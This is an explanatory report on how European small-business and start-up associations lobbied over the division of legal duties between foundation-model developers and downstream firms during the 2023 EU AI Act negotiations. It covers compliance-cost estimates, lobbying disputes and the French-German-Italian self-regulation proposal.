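# Small-business groups and the rules for foundation models in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

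## What was being negotiated, and who spoke for small firms?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. Much of the final year of negotiation was about foundation models, the large AI models on which other companies build their products. Negotiators had to decide how to divide the legal duties between the company that trains such a model and the firm that turns it into a product. Small businesses had a stake in that decision, and several associations claimed to speak for them. EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet, so the term can cover a roofer, a software company or an AI laboratory.

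### A law built around uses

The Act follows the method of EU product-safety law and sorts AI by what people do with it. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a factsheet from the European Small Business Alliance (ESBA), sets out the levels of regulation. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people's behaviour. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI in safety-critical products and in sensitive areas such as biometric identification or the screening of job applicants. For chatbots and similar tools, it mostly requires disclosure. The main duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider must manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A deployer, which uses the system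 in its work, has fewer duties.

Foundation models fit this scheme badly. The Parliament's definition, as the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy reported it, covers a model "trained on broad data at scale" that others can adapt to many different tasks. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, can write advertisements or rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. The company that trained the model may never learn of that use. The firm that sells the ranking tool knows the use, but knows little about how the model came to be. (The final Act says "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for roughly the same thing. A general-purpose AI *system* is a working product that may have such a model inside it.)

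### Three starting texts

The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both approve an EU law of this kind. Each first adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal. Small teams from both, joined by the Commission, then negotiate a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, and both institutions vote on that text. The last trilogue on the AI Act took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023).

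The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for foundation models, which were then little known outside the field. Small-business groups disliked it for other reasons. In *The European Commission's proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Finnish enterprise federation Suomen Yrittäjät called it excessively burdensome for smaller firms that develop, provide or use AI. The European AI Forum, a group of national AI associations from Germany, France and elsewhere, complained in its *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the definition of AI covered almost any software. Cost was a main theme of Small Business Standards' *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021). The Commission had estimated that conformity assessment and certification would cost about €5,000 to €7,000. Small Business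 Standards answered that this covered only the auditor's bill, and that adding consultants and staff time would multiply the cost. The reply does not discuss general-purpose models.

The Council took up these models first. Its chair rotates among governments every six months, and the law firm Taylor Wessing describes how three successive chairs made the text stricter. Slovenia's draft excluded general-purpose AI as such from the Act, so duties arose only when somebody put it to a use the Act covered. France's draft attached some duties to any general-purpose system that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech draft proposed the full set of high-risk duties for such systems. The common position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 kept possible high-risk use as the condition for the general-purpose duties, and its Article 55a(3) exempted SMEs from those duties.

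Parliament dropped the trigger altogether. Its new Article 28b, in the version that two committees agreed in May 2023, applied to every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's eventual use. As Inside Privacy summarised it, a provider would have to:

- show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
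- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- give firms that build on the model extensive documentation and usable instructions;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the official summary of that vote, lists what members added to help SMEs and innovation: exemptions for research and for open-source components, and "regulatory sandboxes", supervised settings where firms can test AI before release. Article 28b itself had no equivalent of the Council's exemption for small model developers.

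### The associations

SMEunited, the broadest of the European groups, is a federation of national craft and small-business organisations. It has about 70 members according to EUbusiness' profile *European craft and SME employers' organisation* (around 2021), and about 65 according to SMEunited's *2025 reporting on activities in relation to the EU Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission has to consult it on employment and social law because it is a recognised European social partner, but that status gave it no special place in the talks on the AI Act, which is a product law. According to the older profile, SMEunited represents more than 12 million enterprises. By 2025 it spoke "on behalf of" 25.8 million, which is its figure for all the SMEs in Europe.

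Most of the firms SMEunited represents would be customers for AI. EUbusiness' *Apply AI Strategy to boost use of AI among SMEs* reported that when the Commission later published a strategy to spread the technology, SMEunited's president, Petri Salminen, stressed that only 12.6% of SMEs used it and named skills, money and a shortage of suitable products as the obstacles. SMEunited has no known statement on foundation models from 2023.

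The European DIGITAL SME Alliance (DIGITAL SME) is a narrower body and was far more vocal. Its members are 30 associations of small technology companies. Its *About us* page puts their combined membership at more than 45,000 firms, though *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, gives about 20,000. Even the larger number is less than 0.2% of Europe's SMEs, but these are the firms most likely to build products on somebody else's model. According to its policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the alliance lobbied both for lower compliance costs and for strict regulation of foundation models.

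Small Business Standards has a more technical job. EU law gives it the task of representing SMEs in the writing of technical standards, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *SME Representation* explains, and the EU and the EFTA states partly fund it. This matters for the AI Act because firms will largely show that they comply by following standards. In 2023 the association commented on the Commission's formal request for AI standards, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). It claimed then to speak for 22.5 million SMEs, again roughly all of them.

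National bodies lobbied in Brussels too. ZDH, the German confederation of skilled crafts, represents about a million businesses with more than 5.6 million workers. BVMW speaks for the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and mid-sized companies. Start-ups had their own organisations, including the European AI Forum and Allied for Startups, a network of more than 40 start-up associations.

Several of these groups belong to one another. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Members and Partners* lists DIGITAL SME as a member of SMEunited and a founding member of Small Business Standards. It does not list BVMW among the alliance's members. ZDH belongs to both SMEunited and Small Business Standards, according to its July 2023 entry in the German lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). ZDH's Brussels office has the same street address as Small Business Standards. DIGITAL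 SME also supplied input for all four detailed parts of Small Business Standards' 2021 reply on the AI Act. So when two of these groups agree, their positions may not be independent. But DIGITAL SME's membership of SMEunited does not make its view of foundation models SMEunited's view, and the craft federations that make up much of SMEunited's membership had other concerns.

### Three kinds of small firm

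ZDH's *Bürokratie-Entlastung* (2023) shows what those worries were. It is an eleven-page list of complaints about EU red tape, dated 28 November 2023, when the trilogues were at their most tense. The only entry on the AI Act comes near the end, after packaging and food waste. ZDH expected craft businesses to resell products with AI inside, some of it high-risk, and did not want them held responsible for software they could not influence. In particular, it argued that a business that put its own name or brand on such a product should not count as the provider. The entry does not mention foundation models. It makes little difference to a heating engineer who resells a smart boiler control whether the manufacturer or the manufacturer's model supplier does the paperwork, as long as the engineer does not have to.

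ZDH's members do use general-purpose tools. ZDH's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a comment on Germany's bill to implement the Act, lists customer communication, price quotations and scheduling as the common uses. ZDH still worries most that firms will become providers by accident, and says a workshop that adapts an AI system with its own customer data should not count as one.

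A software firm that builds on a model is already the provider of whatever it sells. *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (Bathke, 2023) opens with Cequence.io, a Slovak start-up whose tool searches thousands of contracts and answers questions about them. Firms in this trade often cannot afford to train a large model, so they rent access to one through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the owner's computers. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance described this dependence on a handful of suppliers, none of them European, and asked that those suppliers carry a fair share of the duties.

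A start-up that trains its own model would be one of those suppliers. Taylor Wessing reports that Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared heavy rules for foundation models would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. This fear helped turn the German and French governments towards self-regulation in November 2023. Aleph Alpha had just secured funding commitments of $500 million. But the EU defines an SME by a low headcount and either a low turnover or a low balance sheet, so a laboratory with few sales can have a lot of money and still be an SME.

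The three starting texts treated these firms quite differently:

| Starting text | Large developer of a foundation model | Small developer of a foundation model | Small firm selling a high-risk product built on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No specific duties | No specific duties | Provider duties |
| Council, 2022 | Duties if its system could serve high-risk purposes | Exempt | Provider duties |
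| Parliament, 2023 | Article 28b duties | Article 28b duties | Provider duties, with documentation owed by the model's developer |

On paper, the Council's version suited both kinds of technology firm best because it put duties on the large suppliers and spared the small ones. Parliament's version offered the downstream firm more information about more models, but it burdened any start-up that trained one. Calling a position "pro-SME" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which SMEs the position is meant to help.

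### Who is really an SME group?

Some politicians doubted that some groups with "SME" or "start-up" in their names represented small firms. In July 2022 Paul Tang, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wrote to its president, Roberta Metsola, supported by his colleagues Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi. Techzine's *Big tech 'shadow lobbying' under fire in European Parliament* quotes their charge that shell organisations "impersonate being official representatives" of groups such as SMEs while pushing their funders' interests. In October the three filed formal complaints with the EU's Transparency Register, which records lobbyists. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* lists the eight targets: Google, Meta and Amazon; the trade bodies CCIA and IAB Europe; and SME Connect, Allied for Startups and the Connected Commerce Council. SMEunited, DIGITAL SME, ZDH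 and Small Business Standards are not among them.

Most of the accused replied to Lomas for *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (2022). Google and Amazon denied breaking the rules, and Meta had not answered when the article appeared. Allied for Startups said its member associations vote on its priorities every year. The Connected Commerce Council said the register had already looked into it and closed the case in June 2022 without a sanction. Its American website named Amazon and Google as corporate partners, though Amazon said it did not work with the group in Europe. CCIA said it had signed a few joint statements with the campaign in question but had never paid for it. IAB Europe called the idea that it posed as anyone else's representative "absurd". SME Connect acknowledged the presence of large companies but disputed that anyone hid it, describing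 itself as a network of more than 27 organisations with a circle of "Friends of SMEs" for supportive large companies.

The letter and the complaints concerned two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. DIGITAL SME extended the accusation to the AI Act. In its statement on general-purpose AI, it cited the July letter and warned members of Parliament that large technology companies were trying to get such AI excluded from the law. It named no front group that had tried to do this, so the accusation is plausible but, for the AI Act, unproven.

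The dispute was still going on when the trilogues began. In July 2023 two campaign groups asked the register to expel ACT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* (2023). ACT says it represents app developers, but the two groups regard it as a front for Apple. DIGITAL SME also takes a side, since it belongs to the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's app-store terms and whose founders include Spotify and Epic Games.

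## Why did small-business groups fear the burden would fall on them?

DIGITAL SME published its statement on general-purpose AI in October 2022, before either the Council or Parliament had adopted a position. The Commission's draft was still the baseline, and it put the heavy duties on whoever sold a high-risk product. The statement is about a page long, but it is the most detailed known account of the problem by a small-business group.

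### DIGITAL SME's argument

The argument starts from the fact that small firms rent access to large models through an API and never receive the models themselves or their training data.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had no commercial objection to this arrangement and said many small firms had benefited from it. But a firm that sold a high-risk product would be responsible for the whole product, including the foundation model, which it could not inspect. The alliance named five articles of the proposal that it thought an SME could not satisfy. Without access to the source data (Article 10), the firm could not write full technical documentation (Article 11) or make sure that the developer had built in accuracy and robustness (Article 15). It also could not guarantee that the developer had satisfactory systems for managing risk (Article 9) and quality (Article 17). The alliance wrote that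 compliance would at best cost too much, and that at worst it would be impossible and SMEs would be "entirely dependent on the good faith" of the developers.

The alliance also argued that having each customer check the same model would duplicate work, since a few developers supply "potentially hundreds" of smaller companies. If checking the model costs *m* and checking one product's use of it costs *u*, 300 firms that each do both spend 300*m* + 300*u* in total. If the developer checks the model once and passes on the results, the total is *m* + 300*u*. That saves 299*m*, which is a large share of the total only if most of the work is checking the model rather than its use.

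The best evidence on whether certification is cheaper when developers handle it is mixed. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs of the planned law. They thought that when a firm puts a bought AI system into its product unchanged, it would be cheaper for the developer to seek certification, since the developer might sell the same system to others. Elsewhere in the study, they called the benefit of such upstream certification "minimal" and left it out of their cost model. Experts had told them that an advanced product usually needs extra data to fit it to its purpose, so its maker would have to document the adapted system anyway. The cost argument for certification by developers is therefore strongest for firms that adapt a model least, such as those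 that only write instructions for a rented one.

In *European AI Act*, a summary of its 2021 position, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had noted that many SMEs build on openly available tools, and asked whether someone who shares an algorithm with everyone would become legally responsible as its developer. The alliance's 2022 statement partly avoids conflicting with this concern by directing its demand at providers of "cutting-edge" systems, such as large language models.

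### A CV-screening tool

For example, a company of 50 people might sell software that ranks job applicants. The software sends each CV and the employer's criteria to another company's language model, then turns the answer into a score. It is a high-risk system because it is used for recruitment.

| Duty in the Commission's proposal | What the firm can do alone | What it needs from the model's developer |
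|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how a bad ranking could harm applicants, and test for it | Known weaknesses of the model |
| Data (Article 10) | Check any CVs it collected itself | Where the training data came from, and what the developer did about bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe its own software, its instructions to the model and its tests | A description of the model's design, training and testing |
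| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Log each score | The version of the model behind each score |
| Instructions for employers (Article 13) | Write them | The model's limits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters question and overrule a score | Very little |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Measure errors on realistic CVs | Corrections to faults in the model, and notice of updates |
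| Quality management (Article 17) | Run its own procedures | Evidence of the developer's procedures |

The firm can do something about every row, so "impossible" is too strong as a general description. To test for bias, for example, it can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the scores differ, it can strip out the names, rewrite its instructions or change supplier. It cannot find out which training data caused the problem or retrain the model, and it has to run its tests again if the developer updates the model.

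How much this matters depends on what a regulator would accept. Some of the people Renda and colleagues consulted thought that testing a product's outputs should be enough to infer that the training data were adequate. If so, Article 10 would be manageable for the CV firm. But Renda and colleagues found it unclear whether inspectors would want to audit the data themselves. If they did, the firm would have nothing to show them. The alliance's complaint is strongest for Article 10 and the part of Article 11 that describes the model, and weaker for Article 15, where the firm can measure a good deal by testing the model from outside.

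Later evidence supports the worry about information. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies with high-risk systems said they had difficulty getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when they worked with open-source models. So the problem extends beyond large American suppliers that keep their models closed, since a firm that downloads an open model may also find nobody who will explain how its makers trained it.

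### Who else made the case?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had raised the issue slightly earlier in 2022, in its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* to the members of Parliament working on the Act. The letter lists 60 companies and business associations as signatories. Balancing obligations "between large technology developers and smaller providers and users" was the sixth of its seven demands, which also included mandatory sandboxes designed for SMEs, fines that reflect a company's size, and a bigger role for SMEs in standard-setting.

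On 4 October 2023, BVMW, the association of the German *Mittelstand*, and BVDW, which represents Germany's digital industry, called on the trilogue negotiators to agree on rules for foundation models and large language models. According to Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023), they warned that pushing responsibility one-sidedly onto downstream companies would overwhelm many of the mid-sized firms that dominate the German digital sector. They wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections and a review afterwards. They thought a failure to agree would also hurt SMEs, because uncertainty would discourage them from investing in AI. BVDW's president, Dirk Freytag, asked for a fair distribution of duties along the whole value chain, but neither association said what that would be.

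ZDH, the confederation of skilled crafts, raised a different concern, about liability. Its representative Margarete Rudzki gave Bathke the example of an AI-powered garage door that hurts the neighbour's child because its algorithm malfunctions. She asked whether the business that installed the door, its manufacturer, or somebody further up the chain would be liable. She did not mention foundation models. The EU deals with compensation after an accident mainly in separate liability laws, whereas the duties in the table apply before a sale. But both problems have the same root, because a craft business that cannot find out how the software works will struggle to avoid the accident and to prove afterwards that somebody else was at fault.

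Web searches turn up no SMEunited paper on the AI Act from 2021 to 2023, though there may be one on SMEunited's website. The closest statement from a related body is by Small Business Standards (2021), which thought the Commission's proposal was likely to "hamper innovation and overburden SMEs". It was complaining about costs in general and was not speaking for SMEunited.

### How many systems, and at what cost?

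Two numbers made the burden look very large. One is the claim that up to 58% of AI systems could be high-risk, which comes from *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. appliedAI tried to classify 106 examples of AI in business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It found that 19 were probably high-risk (18%), 44 were low-risk and one might be banned under the Act. It could not place the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share would reach 58% only if all of these unclear cases turned out to be high-risk.

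appliedAI did not expect that. After discussions with the EU institutions, it wrote that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower category. It did expect cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, though, and a firm that does so pays the costs whether or not the law required it. The 106 examples came from public sources and were not a representative sample of what small firms sell. The Commission had assumed a share of 5–15%.

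The overall share hardly matters for the CV firm, because appliedAI put nine of the ten human-resources systems it reviewed in the high-risk class. For start-ups in general, a later count in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* is more useful. It examined 628 start-ups under the final Act and found that 142 of the 559 it could classify, or 25.4%, were high-risk. If the other 69 were all high-risk too, the share would be 34%. Some of the uncertainty remained in July 2026, when the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

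The other number is a compliance cost of "well over €300,000" for an SME with 50 employees and a single AI product. It appears in *Joint statement* (2023), which DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, published with national industry bodies on 23 November. They attributed it to "the Commission's own data". The source is the study by Renda and colleagues, which estimated that such a firm would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Only the top of that range is above €300,000, and only slightly.

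The estimate goes back to interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips. He described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of the eleven people who answered a survey found his numbers the most realistic. Renda and colleagues then scaled them down for smaller firms. They assumed that half of most costs would be the same for any firm and that the other half would rise with headcount:

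total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of staff ÷ 100)

At the upper end, the fixed costs come to about €236,000 and the variable costs to about €166,000. A firm of 50 people pays all of the fixed costs and half of the variable costs, or about €319,000. Much of this goes towards setting up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The estimate also includes €62,400 a year for a full-time employee to look after that system.

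A firm that already has a quality system would pay €159,000 to €202,000. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the cost of a quality system, because most companies that make AI already have one. They may be right about most companies, but Renda and colleagues considered SMEs less likely to have one.

Even the lower figures are probably too high for the CV firm in one respect, because they include outside audits, while Article 43 of the Commission's proposal let the provider of a recruitment tool assess its own compliance. Without the audits, which account for roughly €60,000 to €88,000, a firm with no quality system would pay about €156,000 to €231,000. The estimate is too low in other respects. Renda and colleagues left out legal advice, at €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of reaching the market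 late. They also valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists.

Other estimates near €300,000 measure different things. In *The AI Act*, a guest post on DIGITAL SME's website, Pellegrino estimated €301,200 for a model company with 150 staff, or €229,444 if it used publicly supported innovation hubs and testing centres. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year.

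None of this shows how much more a firm pays because it builds on somebody else's model, and the 2021 study did not try to measure that. DIGITALEUROPE quoted the study's figure in support of lighter duties for foundation models, the opposite of what DIGITAL SME wanted. The figure can support either position, because high costs for small firms are a reason to cut the rules and also a reason to move the work to larger companies.

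### Does the risk come from the model or from its use?

DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories wanted the Act to stay focused on "high-risk uses, not specific technologies". That position is the main objection to DIGITAL SME's argument, and it has some force. Renda and colleagues had also concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and use. A developer that cannot foresee what customers will do with its model would never finish managing the risks of every possible use. It might forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service, which would leave the CV firm without a supplier.

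DIGITAL SME responded by asking for a division of labour. Developers would do their "fair share" by making their systems conform to European requirements "as much as possible" before putting them on the market, and the firm that knows how the model will be used would do the rest. This is reasonable, since a developer can describe its training data and tests without knowing what customers will do with the model, but the boundary is vague. A developer can test whether its model links certain names with certain jobs, while only the CV firm can test whether its ranking penalises those names. The alliance did not say who should act if both tests find a small bias.

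DIGITALEUROPE proposed letting companies settle their responsibilities among themselves, under rules focused on cooperation and information exchange. This could work well between two large companies, but a customer with 50 employees will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, which brings back the dependence on good faith that DIGITAL SME complained about. Both sides could accept that risk depends on use, but they disagreed about whether a small customer needs a legal right to information from its supplier.

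Duties on developers can also burden their customers, because a developer can raise its prices or delay a release in Europe. Martin Ragan's start-up Cequence.io, which sells the contract-search tool, is the sort of company that DIGITAL SME wanted to protect. Ragan preferred lighter rules for foundation models. He told Bathke that while a European firm waited for regulators to approve a new model, an American rival could copy the idea and get to market first.

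## How did they answer the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation?

Three governments shared Ragan's fear of slowing European companies down, and in November 2023 their objections nearly derailed the AI Act.

### From tiers to deadlock

Until then the negotiators had been moving towards a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. They reportedly agreed on this principle at the trilogue of 24 October, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). A new AI Office in the Commission would supervise the "high-impact" models, though the negotiators had not settled on a definition of that term. Parliament was giving up the uniform duties of its Article 28b.

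Spain, which then chaired the Council, turned the idea into a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the draft would require all developers to document what their models could and could not do, and to show that they respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) and meet auditing obligations. Another rule addressed the problem DIGITAL SME had raised by requiring companies that licensed a general-purpose system to a business for high-risk uses to supply the information the business needed to comply.

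The talks broke down within days. Kohn and van Neerven date the breakdown to 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecoms working group. The news service Table.Media (2023) dates it to 10 November, when Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical trilogue because Spain had no clear mandate to negotiate. The two accounts probably describe successive meetings, since Parliament does not take part in Council working groups.

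### What the three governments proposed

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal document setting out a negotiating position. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported the plan the next day and quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called it "a declaration of war".

France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) centred on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. As examples of what developers already put in these cards, the governments listed the number of parameters (a measure of the model's size), the intended use, known limitations, the results of bias studies, and security tests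 in which people try to make the model misbehave.

Under the plan, an "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and check that developers applied the model cards. Other companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches during an observation period, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only after analysing the failures and assessing the likely impact.

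The governments argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, because the risks lie in the application. They also wanted to spare companies unnecessary paperwork so that European firms could compete globally. Under this approach, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, as Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The CV-screening firm rents a model like GPT-4.

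The governments had a small-business argument of their own, on behalf of start-ups that train models. The non-paper names no company, but ministers had mentioned two start-ups by name. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned in October that very large companies could cope with an over-strict Act but smaller ones, such as Aleph Alpha, might struggle. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, cited Mistral when he said that "before regulating, we must innovate". Both companies had campaigned against rules for foundation models, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, said the Act could "kill" the company.

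It is less obvious why they rejected tiers. Kohn and van Neerven note that the stricter duties would mainly have affected leading providers from outside Europe. But Aleph Alpha and Mistral wanted to catch up with those providers, and a company that expects to grow has reason to dislike a threshold just above its current level. The lower tier also imposed duties.

### The revised mandate

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers, made model cards the main duty for all developers and left the details to non-binding codes of practice. Members of Parliament discussed it with Council and Commission officials two days later without reaching agreement. Another technical meeting failed on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators were now willing to accept a code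 of conduct if developers also had some basic legal duties, including passing on the technical information that others needed to comply. They still wanted binding rules for models with systemic risk. Spain answered that it would not go beyond codes.

Even so, the draft that Spain sent to the member states' ambassadors the next day included obligations as well as codes. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) would require every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, document it and give firms that build on it enough information to understand its limits and meet their own obligations under the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk would have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. A model would be presumed to have the capabilities for this upper tier if its training took more than 10^26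 FLOPs (arithmetic operations), and to have the necessary reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU could use it. Developers could show compliance by following an approved code of practice. Spain also asked whether governments would exempt open-source models without systemic risk.

The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Table.Media reported that France was still asking for "regulated self-regulation" at that meeting, while other countries were somewhat more flexible.

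### DIGITAL SME's answer

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replied in the days before the final trilogue with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which accepted half of the three governments' plan. The Alliance welcomed deregulation for foundation models from start-ups and medium-sized technology companies. But it argued that large, dominant developers should be regulated, because they would otherwise push the responsibility for compliance onto their customers, especially SMEs.

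The alliance wanted these dominant developers to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body would check the model against the legal requirements. This went further than Spain's draft, which accepted adherence to a code. It was also stricter than the Commission's proposal, which would have let the CV firm assess its own high-risk product. The alliance expected outside assessment to keep compliance costs down for smaller firms, but did not explain how. A certificate would save the CV firm work only if inspectors accepted it as covering the paperwork about the model, or if the developer also had to hand over the documents behind it.

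The alliance wanted a precise definition of "very large foundation models", and suggested three measures: computing power, the number of end users and the number of business users. It took the approach from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. It proposed no figures, and did not say whether a model had to pass one threshold or all three. This is a serious gap, because a start-up could train a fairly small model that thousands of businesses adopt. The start-up would avoid the outside assessment if a model had to pass all three thresholds, but if one were enough, it could face the same assessment as OpenAI, which the alliance is unlikely to have intended. Spain's draft already used two of the three measures, and required developers to notify the Commission if they met either.

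The alliance also asked for a precise definition of high-risk uses, citing the 58% figure that counts every unclear case as high-risk. Its president, Oliver Grün, said the law should regulate applications according to risk, and the underlying models only "if they dominate the market".

Exempting smaller developers altogether would leave the people and firms that use their models with less protection. Mangin's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* reports that in October the European consumer organisation BEUC worried that the tiers would leave only very large companies' generative AI adequately regulated. BEUC was thinking of consumers, but downstream firms have the same problem. If the CV firm rented its model from a European start-up, Spain's draft would have entitled it to documentation, while the alliance's statement offered it nothing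 comparable. In this respect the Council's text was better for small customers than their own association's proposal, though it meant more work for small developers.

The statement exists in two wordings. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), published on 4 December, quotes the alliance as wanting compliance handled "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from". It also quotes the alliance warning against "watering down obligations" for very large models and calling for "clear and strict obligations" to address "power imbalances in the market". None of these phrases is on the alliance's current page, and the title in the page's web address differs from its heading. A copy of the page from June 2026 has the current wording. Web searches turn up no copy of the version that Silicon Republic quoted, so it is unclear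 whether the alliance revised one text or issued two.

Both versions ask for third-party assessment of large models and warn about costs for downstream SMEs. However, the quoted version places most of the risk in the models, whereas Grün's remark on the present page puts applications first. Silicon Republic did not mention the welcome for deregulation or the three thresholds, but its story was short, so the original may have included them. On 6 December, Bathke paraphrased a statement that warned of legal uncertainty. This fits the Silicon Republic version better than the present page, because only the former contains the phrase "legal certainty".

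### A divided business lobby

SMEunited made no known statement on the non-paper. Few of the groups that took a position agreed with DIGITAL SME, and several thought the three governments were right.

Bitkom, Germany's main association for the digital industry, backed the plan outright. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, its president Ralf Wintergerst called tiered regulation the wrong track, because the size of a model does not measure its risk. He added that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build. On the same day Bitkom signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), the joint statement with the €300,000 compliance figure. Its 33 signatories supported governments' efforts to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency, and argued that nobody could measure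 whether a model was "high-impact". The signatories are broad industry associations whose members include both sellers and buyers of AI, and their proposal to let companies divide the responsibilities among themselves avoids choosing between the two groups.

Allied for Startups published *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* (2023) on 23 October, before the three governments' plan, so it was objecting to Parliament's text and the emerging tiers. The network opposed any special rules for foundation models or general-purpose AI, arguing that they would create legal ambiguity, duplicate copyright law and keep start-ups out of the market. It cited a survey from December 2022 in which 45% of start-ups considered their own AI system to be general-purpose. That figure may overstate how many would have had to meet developers' duties, because the start-ups classified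 themselves before Parliament had written its definition of a foundation model, and a company can sell a versatile product without having trained the model inside it. Many of the 45% may have been customers who would have received documentation from developers.

The German AI Association faced this conflict among its own members, more than 400 small firms, start-ups and entrepreneurs, of which some develop models and many others deploy them. In its statement of 30 November (German AI Association, 2023), it agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications. It rejected tiers based on computing power and warned that costly duties or forced disclosure of trade secrets would put European developers at a disadvantage. Yet it wanted developers to give downstream firms enough documentation to comply and to manage their liability, and it supported the spirit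 of the corresponding duty in the compromise text.

The association also argued that such a duty might help European developers. Without documentation, a business that builds on a model takes on a legal risk it cannot assess. Rich developers can offer to cover their customers' legal costs if something goes wrong, but start-ups cannot, so cautious customers would choose the rich developers. Light rules meant to help Aleph Alpha and Mistral could therefore strengthen their American competitors. The argument is good, but it depends on customers caring more about liability than about price or quality.

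DIHK (2023), the umbrella body for Germany's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, had reached a similar position on 15 November, three days before the non-paper. Firms must by law belong to a chamber, so its members range from kiosk owners to the largest listed companies, and most of them would use AI rather than develop foundation models. DIHK considered Parliament's Article 28b unrealistic because no developer could foresee every risk to health, democracy or the environment. But it did not want a voluntary code agreed by the G7 countries to replace binding transparency rules, since SMEs had to be able to rely on what their suppliers told them. It considered the two-tier plan underdeveloped, because many companies thought FLOPs were a poor criterion and a threshold might encourage developers to build weaker models to stay below it.

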